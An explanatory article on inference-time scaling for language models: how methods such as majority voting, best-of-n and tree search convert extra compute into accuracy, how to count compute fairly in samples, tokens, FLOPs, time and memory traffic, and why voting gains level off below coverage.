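# How efficiently different methods turn inference compute into accuracy, and how fast they have improved

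## What is inference compute, and what makes one way of spending it more efficient?

Inference compute is the computation used to produce an answer with a trained language model, including checking or choosing among candidate answers. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, while inference happens each time someone asks a question. For years, developers improved their models mostly by using more compute for training. Since about 2024, they have also used much more for inference, by having the model write at greater length, make several attempts, or have its attempts checked. This is called inference scaling or test-time scaling. Raschka (2026), in *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning*, writes that every major provider now relies on some version of it.

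A method is efficient if it raises accuracy a lot with little extra computation. Efficiency is hard to quantify because the number changes with the target accuracy.

### Tokens, samples and chains of thought

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step it gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $\ell_i$. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

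$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

$T$ is a setting called the temperature. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at $T=1$ and about 7.4 times as likely at $T=0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the highest-scoring token approaches 1. At ordinary temperatures, the same question can therefore get different answers on different tries. Each try is called a sample, and asking more than once can help only because of this randomness.

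A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Researchers first got models to produce one by prompting for it. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1 and reported that its performance kept improving with more thinking time. OpenAI trained o1 to use its chain of thought through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs with good results. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, described o1 as applying the chain of thought in training as well as at inference. Models of this type are now called reasoning models.

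A single answer from a reasoning model can be very long. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled 14,880 answers to competition maths problems from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, at its high-effort setting. About 16% of the answers reached the limit of 81,920 tokens, compared with none at low effort. "One sample" can therefore mean very different amounts of computation, so the choice of unit matters in any comparison.

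### Coverage and verifiers

If a model solves some problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent tries succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. The average of this over all problems is the coverage, or pass@k. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimated it by drawing a large number $N$ of samples per problem, counting the $C$ correct ones, and working out how often a random $k$ of the $N$ would include a correct one:

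$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over problems of } \; 1 - \binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

Coverage turns into accuracy only if something can pick out the correct sample. In programming, test suites often can. Brown and colleagues ran an older coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, and the share of issues solved went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. (Even there the checking was imperfect: 11.3% of the problems had test suites that gave inconsistent verdicts on the same code.)

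Most questions come without a test suite, so a verifier, which is any model or program that judges candidate answers, has to choose among the samples. An outcome verifier scores finished answers, while a process verifier scores individual steps. Coverage is the highest accuracy that any choice among the samples could achieve, and real verifiers fall short of it. On 186 contest problems from 2025 and 2026, Hariri and colleagues drew 80 answers per problem from the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and had the same model score each answer without seeing the solution. Coverage was 94.6%, but the top-scoring answer was right only 86.6% of the time. In the 8% of cases that make up the difference, the samples included a correct answer but the verifier scored a wrong one highest.

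### Where the extra compute can go

Hariri and colleagues treat everything a model could write in reply to a prompt as a tree. The prompt is the root, each possible next token is a branch, and each finished answer is a leaf. They sort methods by where in this tree the extra compute goes.

Inference compute can all go to a single trajectory, an approach called single-trajectory sequential scaling. The model has only one unfinished answer at a time, and extra compute is used to lengthen it, revise it or decide when it ends. One simple method is to suppress the token that would end the answer, so that the model has to keep writing. Other examples are a reasoning model's long chain of thought and sequential revision, in which the model reworks its own earlier answer. This approach needs little coordination, but a model that misreads the problem in its first lines can recover only by noticing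 the mistake later in the same trajectory.

Leaf-level scaling spends compute on generating many answers and compares them only once they are complete. Majority voting (also known as self-consistency) returns the most frequent final answer. Hariri and colleagues prefer to call it plurality voting because the winning answer doesn't need a majority. Best-of-n returns the answer that a verifier scores highest. Neither method cuts off a promising attempt early. The weak point is the final choice, since a larger set of answers also contains more wrong ones that the verifier mistakenly scores highly.

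Prefix-level scaling works on partial solutions, before any answer is finished. Tree search, the main example, scores these partial solutions, expands the ones that score well and drops the rest. This uses little compute on hopeless attempts when the scores are accurate, but inaccurate scores may lead the search to prune every branch that leads to a correct answer, and later compute can't recover those branches. Many practical systems are hybrids, for instance a tree search that ends in a vote.

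All three regimes assume a fixed model, as do the definitions in Raschka's overview and in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), which instead sorts methods into parallel, sequential and hybrid. Test-time training is a fourth family. It updates the model's weights on the test problem, or on data derived from it, before the model answers, which changes the probabilities on the branches themselves.

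### The inference scaling curve

For any model and method one can plot accuracy against the budget. Hariri and colleagues define this inference scaling curve as

$$G(B) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\xi}\big[\,U_x(\hat{o}_B(x;\xi))\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a problem drawn from a set of tasks, $\xi$ stands for all the random draws made while answering it, $\hat{o}_B$ is the answer the system returns within budget $B$, and $U_x$ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. $G(B)$ is the expected accuracy at budget $B$. It depends on the whole system, including the model, the prompt, the verifier and the stopping rule.

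Using more inference compute can lower accuracy. In one test, Hariri and colleagues took a growing set of answers from the model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 and selected the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability. Accuracy fell from 75.6% with one answer to 65.8% with 80, even though coverage rose.

In practice the tasks come from a benchmark, a fixed list of questions with known answers. Five benchmarks account for much of the evidence:

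- GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths word problems.
- MATH contains harder problems, at the level of high-school competitions.
- AIME is a qualifying exam for the USA Math Olympiad.
- GPQA tests expert knowledge of physics, biology and chemistry.
- ARC-AGI consists of puzzles that its designers meant to be very easy for people and hard for language models.

Researchers nearly always plot the curve with a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the budget by the same factor. They use this scale because large gains in coverage usually require multiplying the number of tries. By the coverage formula, a problem with a 1% chance of success per try has coverage of about 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and almost 100% after 1,000. A benchmark mixes problems whose chances of success differ by orders of magnitude, so each multiplication of the budget brings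 more of them within reach. Brown and colleagues found that coverage often followed $\log c \approx a k^{b}$, where $c$ is the coverage, $k$ is the number of samples, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, although some of their curves departed visibly from it.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that the logarithmic axis makes results look better than they are. A straight line on such a chart means steeply diminishing returns. If every tenfold increase in samples adds ten percentage points of accuracy, then starting from one sample, the first ten points take 9 extra samples and the next ten take 90. The line also can't stay straight indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, and over a wide enough range the curve looks like a stretched S.

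### Left, steeper, higher

A better method can improve the curve in three ways, and they are worth very different amounts.

A more efficient method can move the curve to the left, so that reaching any given accuracy takes a constant factor less compute. Brown and colleagues saw something close to this among models of the same family, whose coverage curves had similar slopes and differed mainly in horizontal position. A method can also make the curve steeper, so that each doubling of compute adds more points of accuracy, or raise the ceiling, the accuracy at which more compute stops helping. Forethought rates a constant-factor saving well below the other two. That seems right when asking what a huge budget makes possible, but less so for someone paying for a million routine answers, since a fourfold saving would cut their bill by three quarters.

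The compute multiplier is the factor by which one method needs less inference compute than another to reach the same accuracy. Write $B_A(a)$ for the smallest budget at which method A reaches accuracy $a$, and likewise for B. The multiplier of B over A is then

$$m(a) = \frac{B_A(a)}{B_B(a)}$$

If A needs 64 samples to reach 60% and B needs 16, the multiplier is 4. In this invented example, both methods start at 40% with a single sample. Each doubling of samples adds 5 points for B and 3⅓ for A, until A stops improving at 65%.

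| Accuracy | Samples with A | Samples with B | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 60% | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 65% | about 181 | 32 | about 5.7 |
| 70% | never reached | 64 | no finite value |

The same pair of methods yields a multiplier of 2, 4 or 5.7 depending on where on their curves it is measured. The multiplier is a single number only if B's curve is A's curve shifted to the left. Above A's ceiling, the multiplier is undefined because A can't reach that accuracy with any amount of compute.

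The example also assumes that a sample takes the same amount of compute under both methods. If B runs a verifier on each answer, and verifying takes as much compute as writing the answer, then B's 16 samples use as much compute as 32 of A's, and the multiplier at 60% falls from 4 to 2. Comparing methods at matched compute accounts for this by giving each the same total compute, including verification.

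One can also compare the two curves vertically, by their scores at the same amount of compute. At 64 samples, A scores 60% and B scores 70%, a lead of ten points. Benchmark tables usually give this comparison. The multiplier instead compares the compute the methods need to reach the same score, which makes it the natural measure of how fast efficiency has improved. Neither measure can replace the other, because a ten-point lead might correspond to a small reduction in compute where the curves are steep or an enormous one where they are nearly flat.

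A curve may seem to have reached its ceiling only because the test ended. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) check for this by measuring the slope over the last doubling of the budget, in points per tenfold increase, and treat a slope below 1 point as weak remaining growth. By that measure, A in the example climbs at about 11 points until it reaches its ceiling, and B at about 17. They also warn that a time limit or a cap on the number of turns can flatten a curve. In the cyber-security tests behind *More compute, more capability*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, so a test that stopped at 5 million would have put the ceiling too low.

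The figures in the example are close to a real case. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on the MATH benchmark and chose the search method according to how hard each question was for the model. With 16 generated answers, they nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-n with 64, which gives a multiplier of up to about 4. The saving shrank at larger compute budgets when the system had to estimate difficulty itself. That estimate also took 2,048 samples per question, which they did not include in the compute count.

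Curves can also cross, and then the multiplier drops below 1. In the same experiments, beam search, a tree search that keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions, beat best-of-n at small budgets but often fell behind it at large ones. *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) compares majority voting with a newer method that tries to refute individual claims within the answers. The newer method mostly improves more steadily as the budget grows, but the two curves sometimes cross at intermediate budgets.

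Finally, every measured curve is an estimate, and small errors in accuracy can produce large errors in the multiplier. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculate that on a benchmark of 100 questions, a standard design needs 192,000 generated answers to estimate accuracy at 64 different budgets to within about 3 points, with 95% confidence. Method A in the example gains only 3⅓ points per doubling, so a 3-point error changes the number of samples it seems to need by a factor of almost two. The true multiplier could therefore be about 2 or nearly 8 instead of the measured 4, even without any error in B's curve.

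## How is compute counted when two methods are compared?

A compute multiplier is the ratio of two budgets, so it can change with the unit used to measure them. Researchers use five units: samples, tokens, floating-point operations, elapsed time and dollars. Each unit leaves out some of the work, usually a different amount for each method.

### From samples to operations

The number of samples is the easiest measure of compute to count, but also the least informative. It works when both methods draw the same kind of answer from the same model and do nothing else, such as a vote among 16 answers and a vote among 32. Otherwise it leaves out the length of the answers, the size of the model and any work spent on checking. Counting tokens accounts for length, but it gives the same weight to tokens from an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one, and to tokens the model reads and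 those it writes.

Floating-point operations, or FLOPs, are the individual multiplications and additions that the processor performs, and they allow comparisons between models of different sizes. The usual approximation for a model with $P$ parameters that processes $T$ tokens is

$$C \approx 2PT$$

The formula has a factor of 2 because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 16 billion operations for every token it reads or writes. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so $P$ should be the number of active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, so using its full size in the formula would overstate its compute tenfold.

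Suppose a solver with 8 billion parameters writes 1,000 tokens per answer, and the question is short enough to ignore. One answer takes $2 \times 8\text{ billion} \times 1{,}000 = 1.6 \times 10^{13}$ operations. In majority voting, each vote uses only this much compute, since tallying the answers takes almost none.

A verifier of the same size that only reads each answer and outputs a score adds $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ operations per 1,000-token answer. Each candidate then takes as much compute as two votes, and best-of-16 takes as much as 32 votes. If the verifier instead reads each answer once and then writes four checks of 1,000 tokens each, a candidate takes as much compute as $1 + 1 + 4 = 6$ votes, and best-of-16 takes as much as 96 votes. Comparing this last system with a vote among 16 answers would give it six times as much compute as the vote.

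Real verifiers vary widely in how much compute they use. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, had a 32-billion-parameter model write 32 answers to each AIME 2025 problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier added 2.0% to the operations. It wrote no reasoning of its own and read only the final write-up of each answer, not the chain of thought. Heimdall, a verifier built from the same 32-billion-parameter model, writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Checking each answer once with Heimdall took over 50% more operations than writing the answers.

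### What 2 × parameters leaves out

The $2P$ approximation covers only the multiplications by the model's weights. Each layer also compares the current token with all the earlier ones, a step called attention, which takes more operations as the text gets longer. Montgomery and colleagues use a formula in which attention takes about $4d$ operations per earlier token in every layer, where $d$ is the width of the model's internal vectors. For a common 8-billion-parameter design, with 32 layers and $d = 4{,}096$, attention adds about 3% to the operations for the 1,000th token. By the 30,000th token, attention takes about as many operations as the weights do, so $2P$ counts only about half the total. Leaving attention out therefore favours methods that write very long answers.

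A larger omission is the difference between reading and writing. A model can read a text's tokens in parallel because they are all already there, but it has to write one token at a time because each depends on those before it. At each writing step, the processor must fetch the model's weights from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic for a single token.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates the time for the arithmetic and the time for fetching weights, and counts the longer one. It assumes Nvidia A100 processors that perform 1,248 trillion operations and move 1,555 gigabytes per second. It also assumes that weights take up 4 bits each, so the 8-billion-parameter model fills 4 gigabytes. One processor takes about 2.6 milliseconds to fetch the model and about 0.013 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token.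 Reading 1,000 tokens requires only one fetch, so it takes about 13 milliseconds. Writing 1,000 tokens requires a fetch for each token, so it takes about 2.6 seconds, or 200 times as long for the same number of operations.

Servers narrow the gap by handling many requests in a batch, so that one fetch serves all of them. Wunderlich and colleagues assume batches of 16, at which writing a token still takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one. Applying their formulas to the example gives quite different exchange rates:

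| Method | Operations | Votes for the same operations | Votes for the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, 16 answers | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 16 | 16 |
| Best-of-16, verifier only reads | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ | 32 | about 17 |
| Best-of-16, verifier reads and writes four checks | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 96 | about 81 |

When compute is measured in time, the verifier that only reads adds almost nothing to the total. With batches of about 200, the arithmetic would take as long as the fetching, and the values in the last column would return to 32 and 96. A measurement on an Nvidia H100 is consistent with the table. Montgomery and colleagues' small verifier took 1.66 seconds to score 32 answers that had taken 1,434 seconds to write, which is 0.1% of the time but 2.0% of the operations.

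The count also depends on whether the server stores its work on a passage and reuses it when the passage appears again. The figure of 96 votes assumes that the server processes the answer once and reuses that work for all four of the verifier's checks. If it processed the answer afresh for each check, the figure would be 144 votes. In a tree search, many finished answers share their opening steps, so adding up the full lengths of those answers overstates the compute used.

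Both effects matter in Wunderlich and colleagues' comparison of majority voting with mixture-of-agents. In mixture-of-agents, several copies of a model write answers, then read one another's answers and write new ones, layer after layer, until a last copy merges the results. The best configuration had five copies and four layers, and its estimated time was about 20 times that of a single chain of thought. But much of its computation is reading. If all answers are equally long, it writes five answers from scratch and eleven more after reading five earlier answers each. That takes $5 + 11 \times 6 = 71$ times as many operations as a single answer, or about 31 times as many if the server processes the shared text once per layer.

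Mixture-of-agents beat voting by 2.7 points at budgets that were similar by the comparison's own measure. Matching the budgets in operations would have given voting between 31 and 71 samples. Voting might still have lost, since its accuracy had levelled off at about 10 samples, but a multiplier from this comparison would depend heavily on the unit used to count compute.

Elapsed time doesn't measure how much of the hardware is in use. In Montgomery and colleagues' measurements, generating one answer took 273 seconds, generating four took 288, and generating 128 took 5,514. The first three extra answers added only 15 seconds because the processor had spare capacity. Someone with a processor to themselves could almost ignore that extra work, but a company whose processors are full of other people's requests could not. Spreading the samples over more machines also shortens the wait without reducing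 the work, so comparing methods by elapsed time favors parallel sampling over methods whose steps must run one after another.

### How Kinetics changes the preferred method

Counting memory traffic can reverse the choice between a small model that generates many tokens and a larger one that generates fewer. In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024 problems and plotted accuracy against cost, both with and without memory traffic.

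The traffic that dominates their measure comes from the key-value cache. This is a store of vectors for all the earlier tokens, which saves the model from recomputing them. The processor has to load the whole cache again for each new token, so the total traffic grows with the square of the answer's length. Batching doesn't help much here, because every answer has its own cache and only the prompt's part can be shared. Leaving out the prompt, the cost of $N$ answers of $L$ tokens each is

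$$C \approx N\big[\,2PL + (r + I)\,D\,L^2\,\big]$$

where $D$ is the size of the cache per token, $r$ is a constant that depends on the model's attention design, and $I$ converts memory traffic into operations: it is the number of operations the processor could perform in the time it takes to move one unit of data. The first term is the usual approximation. In the second term, $r$ accounts for the arithmetic of attention and $I$ for loading the cache. Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that for answers longer than 4,096 tokens, the second term is 10 to 1,000 times as large as the first.

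Small models are affected most because their caches aren't much smaller than those of large models. Within the Qwen3 family, doubling the number of parameters makes the cache only 1.18 times as large. The 0.6-billion-parameter model needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache for 32,000 tokens, almost three times the size of its weights, while the 32-billion-parameter model needs 8 gigabytes.

By the older count, 8,000 tokens from the 14-billion-parameter model take about as much compute as 24,000 tokens from the 4-billion-parameter one, which is enough for the small model to finish most problems. By the new count, the small model gets only about 9,000 tokens for the same compute. Its cache per token is about three quarters the size of the larger model's, but compute grows with the square of the length, so the smaller cache allows only about 16% more tokens.

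When only operations count as compute, each model size is the best choice over some range of budgets, and sampling a small model many times reaches high coverage with the least compute. When memory access counts too, the 14-billion-parameter model is more efficient than the 4- and 8-billion-parameter ones, even at accuracies below 40%. It is then better to move up to 14 billion parameters before using longer chains of thought or more samples. Sadhukhan and colleagues report that choosing this way reduces the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of 3.

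I would not carry the figure of 14 billion over to other settings.

The threshold was 7 billion parameters for the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The cost model also assumes a large server with batches so big that fetching the weights adds almost nothing to the total for each request. On a personal computer that handles one request at a time, fetching the weights can account for most of the total, and Sadhukhan and colleagues acknowledge that smaller models may be the better choice there. Sparse attention, which loads only part of the cache for each new token, also makes small models competitive again. Wunderlich and colleagues make the opposite simplification, counting the weights and ignoring the cache, which is more reasonable for short answers than for long ones.

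### What a full count includes

Hariri and colleagues propose a set of reporting rules that would prevent most accounting errors. They split the total into four parts:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{signal}} + C_{\text{control}} + C_{\text{decision}}$$

$C_{\text{gen}}$ covers everything the solver writes, including warm-up answers and text the system later discards. $C_{\text{signal}}$ covers the calls to verifiers or judges, $C_{\text{control}}$ the work of deciding when to stop, and $C_{\text{decision}}$ the final choice. Researchers should plot accuracy against the sum of these four terms. Waiting time, throughput and peak memory can't be added to operation counts, so under the rules, researchers should report them separately.

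The rules also distinguish two kinds of experiment. In the first, several selection rules choose from the same stored answers, so differences in accuracy come only from how well each rule chooses. This experiment can't measure the compute saved by stopping early, because the solver has already written every answer. In the second, each method generates its own answers and stops by its own rule, so that saving can be measured.

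Comparisons can easily leave out some of the compute. In Hariri and colleagues' own charts of best-of-n against voting, the horizontal axis counts generated answers and excludes the verifier's computation, according to the caption. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to read all its own answers to score them, so counting operations would at least roughly double the compute for best-of-n at every point on that model's chart.

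### Errors and the direction of their bias

Leaving out verifier calls makes verifiers look more efficient than they are, especially those that write out their checks. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) counts solutions and written checks against the same compute budget. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, the best number of solutions rose faster than the best number of checks as the budget grew. Montgomery and colleagues cite the paper's finding that written verification can need up to 8 times as much compute as majority voting to reach the same accuracy. Counting verifier calls is particularly important for methods that compare answers in pairs, since 16 answers form 120 pairs and 80 form 3,160.

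Reporting coverage as accuracy assumes a selector that never errs and uses no compute. This favours repeated sampling over writing one better answer, and small models with many samples over large models with few. For gpt-oss-20b at medium effort, the gap that Hariri and colleagues measured was 16 points, twice as wide as for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The best-of-n results in *Kinetics* are also coverage, but this bias can't explain the paper's conclusion, because the small models lost even with a perfect selector.

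Almost every comparison leaves out the compute used to train the verifier, which again favours learned verifiers over voting. To train theirs, Montgomery and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 32,000 problems. That is 320,000 answers, as many as best-of-32 would generate for 10,000 questions, and the training itself took further compute. A company that answers millions of questions can reasonably ignore this one-off compute, but for someone with a few hundred questions it would be most of the total.

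Tuning a method on the test set inflates its accuracy, and methods with more settings to adjust gain more from it. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) varies how often a search calls its verifier. It reports accuracy both for the best setting in hindsight and for the setting chosen on separate validation data, and a user could expect to reproduce only the latter. *Kinetics* reports gains of up to 60 points from sparse attention, but Sadhukhan and colleagues picked the best-scoring settings for each problem in hindsight, and they present the results as an upper bound.

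Choosing among many configurations has a similar effect. Wunderlich and colleagues tried 34 of them on a sample of 1,000 questions, with a margin of error of about 3 points on each score. If 34 equally good configurations had independent errors of that size, the top scorer would look about 3 points better than it really was. The actual effect is probably smaller, because all the configurations were tested on the same questions, but it is uncomfortably close to mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead over voting. The team's rule of using one more copy than there are layers, however, held up fairly well on a second benchmark.

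Comparing methods at equal sample counts favours whichever method writes more per sample. If one method's answers run to 10,000 tokens and another's to 2,000, 16 samples of each differ fivefold in compute under the simple approximation, and by more when attention and the cache are included. The same problem arises when one method's samples require the model to read long inputs, as in mixture-of-agents.

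A token cap usually has the opposite effect. It penalises models that reason at length, because an answer that reaches the cap often has no final result and is scored as wrong. As noted earlier, about 16% of gpt-oss-20b's high-effort answers ended this way. A cap can also make extra samples look more valuable than they would without it, since some succeed only because they are short enough to finish.

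Accuracy at a given budget also depends on how the length cap works. Sadhukhan and colleagues trace their curves for long chains of thought by varying the maximum length, so the low-budget end includes reasoning that the limit cut short. When Montgomery and colleagues limit reasoning, they close the chain of thought at the limit and let the model write a final answer, which gives an unfinished attempt some chance of being right.

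Using list prices to measure compute can bias a comparison in either direction. A price per token includes the provider's margin, its discounts and how fully it uses its hardware, so the model with the lower price may need more operations. Montgomery and colleagues point out that compute is ultimately priced in time rather than FLOPs, which is one reason providers commonly charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. In comparisons over time, a price cut on an unchanged model looks the same as a gain in efficiency. A fall in the dollar cost of a task is therefore only weak evidence that the task takes less compute.

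## How much does majority voting buy, and where does it stop?

Majority voting needs no verifier and no extra training, so researchers use it as the baseline for most other methods. The first few votes usually bring a worthwhile gain in accuracy, which then levels off, often well below coverage (the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct).

### Self-consistency in 2022

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced the method, which they called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They put a few worked examples in the prompt so that the model would reason step by step, sampled 40 answers to each question, and chose the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. They expected this to work because different lines of sound reasoning can reach the same right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to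 different wrong ones.

In one test question, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains of thought reached the right answer, 25, one by calculating 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by calculating 45 − 20.

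On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%, while the much weaker UL2-20B only went from 4.1% to 7.3%. In most cases accuracy levelled off quickly as samples were added, and Wang and colleagues suggested starting with 5 or 10 samples to get most of the gain.

The gain from voting also depends on how the answers are made to vary. Voting over greedy answers from 40 random orderings of the prompt's worked examples raised LaMDA-137B's accuracy on GSM8K only slightly, from 17.1% without voting to 19.2%. Voting over 40 sampled answers raised it to 27.7%.

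Majority voting over two samples is no more accurate than taking a single answer, as *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) points out. If each answer is right with probability $p$, both are right with probability $p^2$. Exactly one is right with probability $2p(1-p)$, and a random tie-break then picks it half the time. The accuracy is therefore $p^2 + p(1-p) = p$, the same as for one answer, but with twice the compute.

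### Why the gains stop

Let $p_a$ be the probability that one sample ends in answer $a$. As the number of samples grows, the share of votes for $a$ approaches $p_a$, by the law of large numbers. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) proved in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that the vote therefore converges on the model's most likely answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the limits for a right answer and a single rival. The chance that the right answer gets more votes tends to 1 if it is more likely than the rival, 0 if it is less likely, and one half if the two are equally likely.

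Leaving exact ties aside, accuracy over a whole benchmark tends to

$$\text{the share of questions on which } p_{\text{right}} > p_a \text{ for every wrong answer } a$$

The right answer can win with 20% of the votes if every wrong answer gets fewer, so the limit for majority voting is the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most likely answer. Coverage has a much higher limit, the share of questions on which $p_{\text{right}}$ is above zero, and adding votes does not close the gap between the two limits.

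How quickly the vote settles depends on the right answer's lead. Suppose the right answer has probability $p$ and its closest rival has probability $q$. Each sample changes the right answer's lead by +1 with probability $p$, by −1 with probability $q$, and otherwise by 0. That change has mean $p-q$ and variance $p+q-(p-q)^2$. After $n$ samples, the lead is approximately normal with $n$ times that mean and variance, so

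$$\Pr(\text{right answer ahead}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,(p-q)}{\sqrt{p+q-(p-q)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a 95% chance, the expression in the brackets has to reach 1.645.

With $p = 0.60$ and $q = 0.30$, the variance is $0.90 - 0.09 = 0.81$, and its square root is 0.9. The bracket becomes $\sqrt{n}/3$, which reaches 1.645, the value for 95%, at about 25 samples. With $p = 0.40$ and $q = 0.35$, the variance is 0.7475, its square root is about 0.865, and the bracket is about $0.058\sqrt{n}$. Reaching the same 95% takes about 800 samples, because the right answer's lead is a sixth as large and the number of votes required grows roughly with the inverse square of the lead.

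The table gives the chance that the right answer is ahead of its rival, assuming the remaining probability is spread thinly over many other answers.

| Right answer against rival | 1 answer | 25 votes | 100 votes | 800 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 against 0.30 | 60% | 95% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.40 against 0.35 | 40% | 61% | 72% | 95% |
| 0.35 against 0.40 | 35% | 39% | 28% | 5% |

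This also helps explain why accuracy over a benchmark can level off long before 800 votes, even if the benchmark has many close questions. On a pair of questions, one from the second row and one from the third, the model averages 37.5% with a single answer. With 25 votes the average rises to 50%, because the minor answers no longer win. It is still 50% at 800 votes, because the extra votes raise accuracy on one question exactly as much as they lower it on the other.

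### More votes can lower accuracy

When a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, a majority vote with enough samples will almost always be wrong too. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) shows that with $N$ votes, the right answer's chance of winning is below $e^{-N(\sqrt{q}-\sqrt{p})^2}$, where $p$ is the probability that a single vote is right and $q$ is the probability that it gives the most likely wrong answer. Chen and colleagues give an example from AVERITEC, a set of fact-checking questions with four possible verdicts. On one question, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time. With 100 votes, the right verdict's chance of winning is below 7% by the bound and about 1% by the normal approximation.

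On a mixed set of questions, more votes help with some and hurt with others, and the two effects can occur at different speeds. Chen and colleagues analysed a simple case in which every question has two possible answers. A share $\alpha$ of the questions is easy, meaning that each try is right with a probability $p_1$ above one half, and the rest are hard, with a probability $p_2$ below one half.

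Take $p_1 = 0.85$ and $p_2 = 0.40$, one of the pairs they tested, and suppose that 60% of the questions are easy. Accuracy is 67.0% with one answer, 70.4% with three votes and 71.1% with five. It then slips to 70.9% with seven, and with 25 it is 66.2%, lower than with one answer. By 101 votes it is about 61%, close to its limit of 60%. The easy questions are nearly all settled after five votes, while the hard ones, being closer to even, go on getting worse for much longer. Chen and colleagues' formula for the best number of votes,

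$$K^* = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}$$

gives 5.2 here, which rounds to the observed peak.

Accuracy rises and then falls if the chance of a correct vote is further from 50% on easy questions than on hard ones ($p_1 + p_2 > 1$) and there are enough easy questions for the first extra votes to help. (The printed theorem reverses the condition on $\alpha$, but the paper's worked examples are correct.) With $p_1 = 0.65$ and $p_2 = 0.10$, accuracy can fall and then rise.

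On AVERITEC, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 rose and then fell as the number of votes went from 2 to 1,000. Popular wrong answers are likely when an old model like this chooses among a few options. Published results for newer reasoning models show little sign of a large decline, but many report only one or two vote counts and could miss a peak in between.

### How far voting falls short of coverage

In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured the widest gap between coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, and the accuracy of the answers selected. They drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried selecting answers by majority voting, with a reward model (a learned scorer of answers), and by a vote weighted by that model's scores. The largest improvement in accuracy from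 any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%, which is about one more problem solved with a hundred times the compute.

Most of the gain in coverage came from problems the model solved very rarely, and a handful of right answers among thousands can't change which answer is most common. At least on GSM8K, an easier benchmark, most of these successes were not lucky guesses. The team checked 105 chains of thought behind correct answers by hand and found over 90% of them sound.

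Reasoning models have a much smaller gap on competition maths. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open models on 150 contest questions, with 16 answers per vote. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and coverage was 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, at least one of the 16 answers was right in only 43% of cases. Even a perfect verifier choosing among these answers would therefore fix fewer than half of the vote's errors. (The 95% interval runs from 32% to 56%.)

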